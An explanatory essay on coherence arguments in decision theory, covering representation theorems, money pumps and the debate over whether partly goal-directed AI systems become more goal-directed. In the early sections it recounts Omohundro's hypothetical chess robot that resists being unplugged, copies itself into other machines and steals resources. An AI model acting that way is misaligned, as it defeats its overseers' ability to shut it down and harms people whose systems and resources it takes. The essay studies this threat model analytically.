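# Coherence arguments, and whether they imply that partly goal-directed systems become more goal-directed

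## The claim in dispute and the ideas it rests on

Coherence arguments, which come from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, are arguments that an agent with inconsistent preferences will in some situations give up things it values and get nothing in return. An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a computer program, and its preferences are inconsistent if they break certain rules. Some writers on AI safety argue that capable AI systems will avoid such losses and will therefore act as if they were maximising a quantity known as expected utility. They predict that these systems will, as a result, pursue their goals with a determination that could endanger people. Critics mostly accept that some inconsistent agents lose things, but dispute the conclusions drawn from this.

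Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a program, Assistant-Bot, that arranges a gym membership for its user. It first accepts a membership at $5 a week, then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Grace supposes that Assistant-Bot wants the user to have a membership, prefers a better membership to a worse one and wants the user to keep money, but weighs these wants differently from one offer to the next. The dispute is over whether such a system would become more single-minded if it could revise itself or if somebody trained it further.

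### Preferences, utility and loss

An outcome is a way things could turn out, and an agent with a preference ranks one outcome above another. An outcome can describe the world at one moment, such as "the user has a gym membership on Friday". It can also be a whole history, including every action the agent took along the way. Much of the dispute depends on which kind of outcome the agent cares about. Few real choices have a guaranteed result, so decision theorists work with lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability.

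A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, works with fruit. Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, paying an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of accepting is

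0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75

against 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent should trade. It hardly needs the sum, because an orange and three plums are each worth more to it than an apple. Cut the tails prize to a single plum and the probabilities begin to matter. Accepting now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, still better than 1, although half the time the agent finishes with a plum that it likes less than the apple it gave away. With a coin that lands heads only one time in four, the figure drops to 0.875 and the agent should keep its apple.

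An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices an observer can represent as always picking the option with the highest expected utility. The agent need not use any numbers itself. Yudkowsky's example is Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000, and never meets one in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well, even if he thinks it taboo to put a price on a life. The theory also does not determine what an agent should value.

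A dominated strategy is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. This is much the same mistake Assistant-Bot made with the gym. We can see that it's a mistake without knowing how much Alice likes oranges, because she bought them for 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3.

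Preferences are coherent if they satisfy four rules, or axioms, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Circular preferences violate these rules. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will waste time and energy driving from city to city and keep returning to where they started. A trader who noticed the circle could charge them for each leg of the trip, and philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

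Goal-directedness, the last of these ideas, is the vaguest. An agent is goal-directed to the extent that it reliably acts, across varied situations, to bring about certain outcomes. Grace illustrates partial goal-directedness with two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel. The car covers less ground in any direction than it would if either person drove alone. Neither Grace nor Shah, the main critic on this point, offers a formal measure. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah acknowledges defining the category by "fuzzy intuitions", which makes any claim that coherence increases goal-directedness harder to test.

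### From avoidable losses to strong goals

Laid out as a chain, the argument runs:

1. An agent with incoherent preferences will, in some situations, lose things it values for nothing.
2. A highly capable agent will not accept such losses.
3. So a highly capable agent will act as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. So a highly capable agent will be strongly goal-directed.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Bales credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with the part of the argument that leads to expected utility, and calls that part "surprisingly simple". It is attractive because it needs almost no information about how a system works inside. Omohundro applied it to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, arguing that they all face the same pressures once they are powerful enough.

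The argument matters for safety because of its conclusion about goals. Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess and values nothing except winning games. It will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while switched off. It will also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources so that it can play more chess. This behavior requires no malice and no goal beyond chess, but it does require the robot to pursue chess relentlessly, even in situations far removed from a chess game. A robot that wanted to win only weakly and inconsistently would be much less worrying.

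Each step of the argument needs an unstated assumption. One step is the claim that capable agents will not accept losses. Shah, who describes this view before criticising it, gives the usual reason, which is that if people could notice a failure of coherence in an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could notice it too. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that human observers would be unable to see the remaining inconsistencies. This is plausible for large losses that actually occur, but an agent has no obvious reason to repair an inconsistency that never causes it a loss in the situations it meets.

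The step from "accepts no such losses" to "maximises expected utility" holds only if maximising is the only way to avoid those losses. An agent that kept its odd preferences but declined the ruinous trades would be a counterexample. The final step, to strong goal-directedness, holds only if an observer can infer something about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility. Shah denies this because any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, fits some utility function.

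### What agents must be, and how they change

The claims so far concern what a sufficiently capable agent must be like. A more modest claim is that an agent that already has some goals, but pursues them inconsistently, faces pressure to become more coherent, and that yielding to this pressure usually makes it more goal-directed. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page Grace wrote for the research group AI Impacts, states this most plainly. It rejects outright the stronger claims about what agents must be like, but accepts that there is a pressure of unknown strength, perhaps too weak to matter in many cases, on systems with "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

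The two claims fail under different conditions. A single possible example of a capable, coherent agent without goals refutes the claim about what agents must be, even if nobody is likely to build one. It does not refute the claim about change, which is about which developments are more probable than others. But the claim about change can be true and still matter little. If the pressure is weak, or if fixing an inconsistency is worse for the agent than living with it, the agent may stay inconsistent indefinitely. The claim also cannot explain where goals come from, because the pressure has no effect on a system with no preferences at all.

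The claim also has two parts, and one could be true without the other. If Assistant-Bot does become coherent, it might settle on fixed weights for money and for morning classes, and become a shrewder buyer of gym memberships. It would be just as coherent if it cared only about agreeing to whatever a salesperson proposes, in which case its original purchases were not mistakes. Grace's "guess" is that the shrewder buyer is the normal result, because a reformed agent will tend to resemble its earlier self with fewer conflicts.

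Grace names three sources of pressure towards coherence, which are the agent's own incentive to reform, the incentives of whoever designs or selects it, and the advantage that coherent agents may have in competition with incoherent ones. These sources differ a good deal in which weaknesses they can remove. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed the habit because the bird's ancestors had not lived among such bumpers. On this account, evolution produces rational behaviour only in situations that occur, and commercial rivals likewise exploit only the mistakes they have found. A system that examines and rewrites itself could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and would have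 reason to remove them wherever the repair takes little enough effort.

In theory, self-revision is the most far-reaching of these pressures, but Omohundro had little evidence that software would edit its own preferences. In the 2008 talk, he called self-improvement "a force of nature" and supported this with evidence about people, who were spending $8 billion on self-improvement.

### How the argument developed

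Economists had taught the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory as an account of rational choice for decades before anyone used it to forecast the behaviour of AI. Omohundro recognised that there is little reason to expect a system with a complicated history to obey a particular list of axioms. He argued instead that a system that breaks the axioms has "vulnerabilities", where it uses up space, time, matter or energy with no benefit by its own standards, and that self-improvement will tend to remove them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that self-improving systems converge on the architecture of von Neumann's economics. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, connected this argument to the tendencies that worry safety researchers, and described them as present in advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them.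 Yudkowsky wrote the best-known popular version of the argument in 2017.

Most of the replies appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum, which lists the main ones with their dates on its index page *Coherence Arguments*. Shah's objection appeared in December 2018, a few months before Yudkowsky's essay was posted there in May 2019. Grace answered Shah in March 2021. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step in the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that none of the theorems people cite shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* followed in August 2024.

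The argument revived in 2026, when at least four forum posts linked to Shah's essay between January and May. Thornley had asked whether avoiding dominated strategies makes an agent an expected-utility maximiser. One of the new posts, *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, and a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Savage Without Monotonicity*, examine the converse, whether maximising expected utility keeps an agent away from dominated strategies. It does not always do so in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. If there are infinitely many possible states of the world, an option can tie in expected utility with an improved version of itself, so the maximiser has no reason to take the better one.

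### Which evidence bears on which step

Mathematical proofs can show that preferences obeying certain axioms fit a utility function. These proofs are as certain as anything in the debate, but they don't establish whether any real system obeys the axioms. Constructed trading scenarios provide evidence about whether incoherent agents lose things. They support the further claim about capable agents only if a capable agent would face these trades and had no other way to escape them. Whether maximising expected utility involves having strong goals is partly a question of definition, so an invented agent like the twitching robot counts as evidence on that question even though nobody would build it.

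The claim about change needs other support. Reasoning about self-revision and selection can show that an incentive exists, but its strength is an empirical matter. Experiments on people and animals show how much consistency a long history of selection has produced in creatures that cannot rewrite their own preferences at will. Measurements of language models come closest to the original question, because researchers can compare weaker models with stronger ones, but it is easy to read too much into the results. A model might grow more consistent because its training rewarded consistent answers, not because inconsistency led to avoidable losses. A model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may also do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers.

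## What the representation theorems prove

The claim that capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers owes much of its credibility to mathematics, especially to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. This is a representation theorem, meaning it proves that a utility function can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms. Writers on AI safety often cite several related results alongside it. These results start from different assumptions, and most do not involve losses.

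### The four axioms

The notation X ≿ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. If X ≿ Y holds but Y ≿ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. When X and Z are themselves lotteries, only the overall probability of each final outcome counts.

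- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: for all X, Y and Z, if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. This rules out circles like the one through Memphis, New York and Chicago.
- Independence: for all X, Y and Z, and every p with 0 < p < 1, X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers.
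- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A small enough risk of the worst option does not spoil the best one, and a small enough chance of the best does not redeem the worst.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Some economists define preferences simply as choices, which makes completeness automatic, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and an agent can choose an option without having made one. If an agent has no preference between two options, and still has none after one of them improves slightly, it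 has a preferential gap, which violates the axiom.

Continuity can also look unreasonable. Many people say they would not risk their lives for any chance of winning $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny risk of being hit by a car. People most famously break the independence axiom in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

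The "if and only if" in independence is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the left-to-right half, which allows preferences that no utility function fits. Suppose there are just two outcomes, one good and one bad, and an agent considers any lottery with some chance of the good outcome, even one in a billion, exactly as good as getting it for certain. Only the certainty of the bad outcome is worse. A utility function would have to give the good outcome a higher number, so a better chance of it would have a higher expected utility, but this agent is indifferent between all nonzero chances. The right-to-left half of the axiom rules out these preferences.

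### The theorem and how the proof works

Take a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≿ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X) is the expected utility of X. The function u is unique up to positive linear rescaling. This means that any other function that fits the same preferences has the form au + b, with a greater than 0.

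The proof shows how to build u. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) illustrates the construction with holidays. Suppose that the agent strictly prefers a trip to Paris (A) to a trip to Rome (B), and strictly prefers B to a trip to a remote village (C).

1. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best one, A, and a worst one, C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.
2. Independence makes a higher chance of Paris better than a lower one. Compare 0.40A + 0.60C with 0.35A + 0.65C. Both lotteries contain a 35% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. They differ only in the remaining 5%, which goes to A in one lottery and to C in the other. Since A ≻ C, the agent must prefer the lottery with the 40% chance.
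3. Continuity gives Rome a number. Start with the village for certain and gradually raise the chance of Paris. At first the gamble is worse than Rome, and later it is better. At the boundary it can be neither, because continuity would then let somebody nudge the chance up or down a little without changing the verdict. By completeness, the gamble at the boundary ties with Rome, and by step 2 there is only one such gamble. Suppose it is the one with a 70% chance of Paris, so that B ~ 0.7A + 0.3C. Set u(B) = 0.7.
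4. Independence allows substitution. Take the lottery 0.5B + 0.5C and replace B with the gamble that ties with it. The result is 0.5(0.7A + 0.3C) + 0.5C, which comes to 0.35A + 0.65C. The agent is indifferent between this and the lottery it replaced.
5. Transitivity joins steps 2 and 4. The agent prefers 0.4A + 0.6C to 0.35A + 0.65C, which ties with 0.5B + 0.5C. So it must prefer a 40% chance of Paris to a 50% chance of Rome, when the village is the alternative in both cases.

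Comparing the expected utilities gives the same result. The even chance of Rome has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, and the 40% chance of Paris has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40. The agent's earlier answer about Rome and the 70% gamble had already settled this choice, so there was no need to ask about it.

The procedure works for any finite number of outcomes. An observer can replace each outcome in a lottery with the Paris-or-village gamble that the agent likes equally well, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between Paris and the village. The probability of Paris in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and by step 2 the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

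The converse of the theorem is easier to prove. If an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. They satisfy independence because mixing each of two lotteries with Z multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each. They satisfy continuity because the expected utility of a mixture changes continuously with the probabilities. An agent that violates any of the axioms therefore has no utility function whose expected value represents its preferences.

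Utilities are unique only up to rescaling, so their zero point and unit are matters of convention, as with temperature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.75 and 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 describe the same preferences, since each is four times the old number plus one. On both scales Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers don't measure how much an agent cares in absolute terms. Two people could rank every lottery identically even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad of the three.

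This arithmetic requires more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose one 50-50 gamble has prizes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. If only the order of the numbers matters, the top prize could just as well be numbered 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5. The agent's preferences between lotteries fix the distances between the numbers.

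The theorem does not make utility a measure of money or pleasure. A person with $1,000 may refuse to stake it on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. The refusal fits the axioms if u($1,000) is greater than 0.2 × u($10,000) + 0.8 × u($0). Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as whatever makes it legitimate to calculate with averages.

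### A compact description of choices

Shah treats the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a record of which outcome the agent would choose from each pair has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 10 outcomes contains the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over these outcomes, so no record could cover every pair of lotteries. But if the agent satisfies the axioms, 10 numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to work out every choice it would make.

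This is a real achievement, but the theorem places no restriction on the 10 numbers. Shah also considers a world where an AI could predict everything with certainty. There would be no lotteries to compare, so the independence and continuity axioms would not apply, and only a consistent ranking of outcomes would remain. Shah finds it hard to believe that anyone could infer from such a ranking alone that an AI is dangerous. This seems right about what the axioms contribute, because any argument for danger has to draw on what the agent ranks highly, and the theorem doesn't specify that.

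### Results about uncertain choices and beliefs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, like the odds at a roulette table. Most decisions do not come with known probabilities. The other results cited in discussions of coherence concern agents that must form their own beliefs about what will happen.

| Result | Starting assumptions | Conclusion | Does it involve losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
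| Savage | Preferences between acts obey six axioms | One probability function, with a utility function, fits the preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences between propositions obey a different set of axioms | At least one pair of probability and desirability functions fits | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief obey certain axioms | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities | No |
| Dutch books | The agent bets at prices that match its beliefs | A guaranteed loss is possible exactly when the beliefs break certain rules | Yes, through beliefs |
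| Complete class | Preferences over results in each set of circumstances are complete and transitive | The undominated policies are those that maximise expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

In Savage's 1954 theory, an agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Walking without an umbrella, for example, is comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. An observer can learn about the agent's beliefs from these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's axioms include completeness, transitivity and a counterpart of independence known as the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two acts ignores any states where both have the same outcome. Other axioms prevent the value of an outcome from depending on the state it occurs in, and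 the size of a prize from affecting which event the agent would rather bet on. The rest ensure that the agent has at least one strict preference and that it can divide the possible states into events of very small probability.

Savage's conclusion is strong because the agent's preferences fix its probabilities uniquely. But the theorem requires the agent to have preferences about a huge range of acts, including impossible ones. For example, if one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", there has to be an act that produces that outcome when the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why a rational agent should have any view about such an act, although the proof needs one.

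The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by having the agent rank propositions, including propositions about what it will do. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ if p is true. So the desirability of rain depends on how good each kind of rainy day would be and how likely each kind is, given that it rains. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem in the 1960s. It requires a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that places "p or q" between p and q when the two cannot both be true. It also requires a more technical condition called impartiality, of which Jeffrey wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it". The conclusion is weaker than Savage's, because the same preferences can fit two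 probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

The physicist Richard Cox's theorem covers only beliefs. If an agent's degrees of belief satisfy Cox's axioms, they can be translated into probabilities that follow the usual rules. An agent could satisfy these axioms without having any preferences.

Dutch book arguments also concern beliefs, but they do involve losses. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They have spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever the weather. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* states that a bookmaker can arrange such a guaranteed loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. According to a companion result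 about changes of belief, only agents that update by conditionalisation are safe from a guaranteed loss. Conditionalisation means that after learning a fact, an agent adopts the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that the fact was true.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the closest of these results to the claim about capable agents. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each possible observation. For example, three simple policies for a day out are to pack a raincoat, a sunhat or a blanket. The raincoat has a utility of 8 if it rains and 0 if it is dry, the sunhat has a utility of 0 if it rains and 8 if it is dry, and the blanket has a utility of 3 either way. Neither the raincoat nor the sunhat is better than the blanket in both kinds of weather. But flipping a fair coin to choose between them has an expected utility of 4 in either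 weather, so the coin flip dominates the blanket. The blanket is also never the best choice for an expected-utility maximiser, because whatever probability the agent gives to rain, either the raincoat or the sunhat has an expected utility of at least 4.

The theorem generalises this match. A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to every possible set of circumstances. This connects avoiding losses with maximising expected utility, but the example assumed utilities for the raincoat, the sunhat and the blanket from the start, and the comparison with the coin flip already averaged them. The theorem shows that an agent with settled preferences about results should act as if it had probabilities, but it gives no reason for the agent to have those preferences.

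### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Thornley argues that none of the cited results shows that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and checking each result supports him. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker connect axioms with a representation and involve no trades or losses. Dutch books do involve losses, but an agent with coherent beliefs can still have circular preferences. The complete class theorem does not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

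Omohundro did try to prove something like the missing result in a 2007 paper, by deriving expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley identifies two mistakes in the attempt. Omohundro leaves out continuity, and he assumes that preferences without circles must form a complete ranking. Someone might prefer a trip to Paris with breakfast to the same trip without it, but have a preferential gap between each of these and a trip to Rome. These preferences contain no circle for a trader to exploit, but no number can represent the value of Rome. A number higher or lower than that of either Paris trip would imply a preference the person lacks, and Rome's number can't equal both because the two Paris trips have different numbers.

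In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the argument for completeness fails, perhaps because an agent can protect itself with a suitable policy for choosing, the other three arguments depend on an unsupported assumption.

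Many readers objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems*. One commented, "Of course the VNM [von Neumann–Morgenstern] theorem IS a coherence theorem", and compared Thornley's claim to denying that Arrow's impossibility theorem is really about voting. Thornley answered that the essay defines "coherence theorem" in its second sentence and never denies that the cited theorems exist. The term is still used more broadly. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern result to mathematicians as "the classical coherence theorem".

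Shah's objection was more technical. Thornley had contrasted theorems with money-pump arguments, saying that the arguments need substantive assumptions and theorems do not. Shah replied that theorems have assumptions too, namely the conditions after "suppose", and offered a small theorem in which one condition is that nobody can pump money out of the agent. The agent can name, for any two possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other, with a negative amount if it would need compensation. Suppose it would pay $2 to move from world 1 to world 2, and $3 to move from world 2 to world 3. It must then demand at least $5 to go back to world 1, because otherwise it would finish where it started with less money.

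Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out circles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. It also implicitly assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Shah had acknowledged this when presenting the theorem, and by the end of the exchange the two agreed about the mathematics. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had merely left a condition out of an informal summary.

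That remaining disagreement matters little for whether capable agents will maximise expected utility. Each of the cited results that ends with an expected-utility maximiser assumes complete preferences, whether or not anyone calls it a coherence theorem. Citing one of them therefore isn't enough to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximises expected utility. That step needs a separate argument that the agent's preferences are complete. Levine states the theorem first, then separately appeals to competition as a reason to expect agents to fit it. That appeal rests on a conjecture about the world, which no proof about lotteries can confirm.

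### From a representation to an agent

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used proof-checking software to verify that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for an expected-utility function to exist. But the theorem doesn't show how a particular agent makes its choices, even if the agent satisfies the axioms. It applies equally to a program that calculates expected utilities and to one that looks up the same choices in an enormous table. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that preferences satisfying Savage's axioms may also fit another formula that is closer to how the agent actually makes decisions.

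The theorems also do not obviously give anyone a reason to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorems cannot justify that rule. The rule is redundant for someone who satisfies the axioms, because their choices already maximise expected utility, and someone who violates the axioms has no utility function of the required kind to maximise.

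A proof can be valid even when almost no agent satisfies its axioms. Li also wrote a computer-checked version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but its continuity axiom applies even when the middle option ties with the best one. It then requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be better than the best option alone, which contradicts Li's own lemma that such a mixture is always worse. Only an agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies this version of the axioms. The software still accepts the proof because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms.

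## Trading scenarios that punish inconsistent preferences

The representation theorems give no reason to obey their axioms, so philosophers have tried to supply one with money pumps. In a money pump, an agent that breaks an axiom ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The simplest pumps work only against agents that don't look ahead. Later ones also work against agents that do, but they need more assumptions about how those agents reason.

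### The pizza pump

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a customer who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza when the offers to trade begin.

| Offer | Why the customer accepts | Slice held | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Mushroom | 0 |
| Pineapple for mushroom, price one cent | Prefers pineapple to mushroom | Pineapple | −1 cent |
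| Onion for pineapple, free | Prefers onion to pineapple | Onion | −1 cent |
| Mushroom for onion, free | Prefers mushroom to onion | Mushroom | −1 cent |

The customer now has the original slice and one cent less. A second round would bring the loss to two cents, and nothing in the customer's preferences prevents a third. A customer who ranked the three toppings in any of the six possible orders would have avoided the loss.

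For people who don't care enough about toppings to pay a cent, Yudkowsky suggests thinking of a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house to burn down. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes more generally that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by enough to pay some small price for it. The assumption is necessary because no money pump could exploit an agent that never paid for anything.

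In the first published example, from 1955, an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The head of department collects $25 for each change of post (original story quoted in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*).

### Agents that look ahead

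The pizza customer treated each offer as if it were the last. A fair test should let the customer know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing money to a trader who knows more than you isn't evidence of bad preferences. With that knowledge, the customer can use backward induction, predicting the last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones.

1. At the third offer, the customer would be holding onion and would swap it for mushroom.
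2. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with mushroom, while refusing it means keeping pineapple. The customer prefers pineapple, so they would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore means getting pineapple for one cent, while refusing it means keeping mushroom. The customer accepts.

In this money pump, a customer who sees the exploitation coming makes the first trade, which is good by their own standards, and refuses the second, so the pump fails. People sometimes object to money pumps by claiming that such an agent would refuse to trade at all, which would also make the pump fail.

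*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) described a pump that foresight cannot stop, because the trader repeats any refused offer in the next round. There are three rounds, and the trader now charges the cent for the swap from onion to mushroom. In the last round, the customer will accept any offer, because each one is for a topping they prefer to the one they hold. In the second round, a customer holding pineapple will end up with mushroom less a cent if they accept and onion if they refuse, so they accept. A customer still holding mushroom will end up with onion if they accept and pineapple if they refuse, so they accept too. Accepting in the first round therefore leads to mushroom less a cent, and refusing leads to onion. The customer prefers mushroom to onion by more than a cent, so they accept and end up with the topping they started with, less a cent.

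The weak point in this reasoning is its prediction of what the customer would do after refusing the first offer, since refusing would itself be a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that someone who has just made one mistake has reason to doubt that they will choose well later. If the customer has such doubts, the prediction that refusing leads to onion no longer holds, and neither does the case for accepting the first offer.

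In their own money pump, the seller avoids the problem by asking for the money first. The customer again starts with mushroom, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

1. The trader offers to go away for one cent, leaving the customer with the mushroom slice.
2. If the customer refuses, the trader offers onion for mushroom.
3. If the customer refuses again, the trader offers pineapple for mushroom.

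At the third offer, the customer would take the pineapple. At the second, they would take the onion, because they prefer it to the pineapple they would otherwise get. The first offer is therefore a choice between paying a cent to end up with mushroom and ending up with onion, and the customer pays. They could have kept the mushroom slice for free by refusing all three offers.

This pump does not depend on what the customer would do after a mistake. If refusing the first two offers were sensible, the customer would then take the pineapple. But they would have just turned down onion, which they like better, so the second refusal wasn't sensible. If refusing only the first offer were sensible, the customer would then take the onion. But they would have turned down mushroom for a cent, which they also like better, so that refusal wasn't sensible either. *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids the foresight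 objection in a different way, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified pump.

The amounts can be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the sequence so that the first offer costs $1,000,000.02 and each later offer costs one cent less than the one before. If a one-cent difference in price never changes the customer's preferences, the same reasoning makes them pay the full sum at once. The sequence has about 100 million offers, but the trader has to make only the first, provided the customer believes the rest would follow. Hardly anyone would keep the same pizza preferences at those prices, so the example is more useful for showing that the loss has no upper limit in principle than for describing a real danger.

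### The Allais choices

In 1953, Allais first published his challenge to the independence axiom, the rule about mixing the same third lottery into two options. The dollar version that Gustafsson uses has four lotteries, each with a 1%, a 10% and an 89% chance of the prizes shown.

| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
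| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because lottery 1 would make them millionaires for certain. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because they will probably win nothing in either case and may as well try for the bigger prize. But the two pairs differ only in the 89% column, where both lotteries in a pair have the same outcome.

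No utility function fits this pattern. Preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m),

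which is the exact opposite. Caution about money doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument allows any values for u. A person may consider the second to fifth millions almost worthless, but then they should choose lottery 3 as well as lottery 1.

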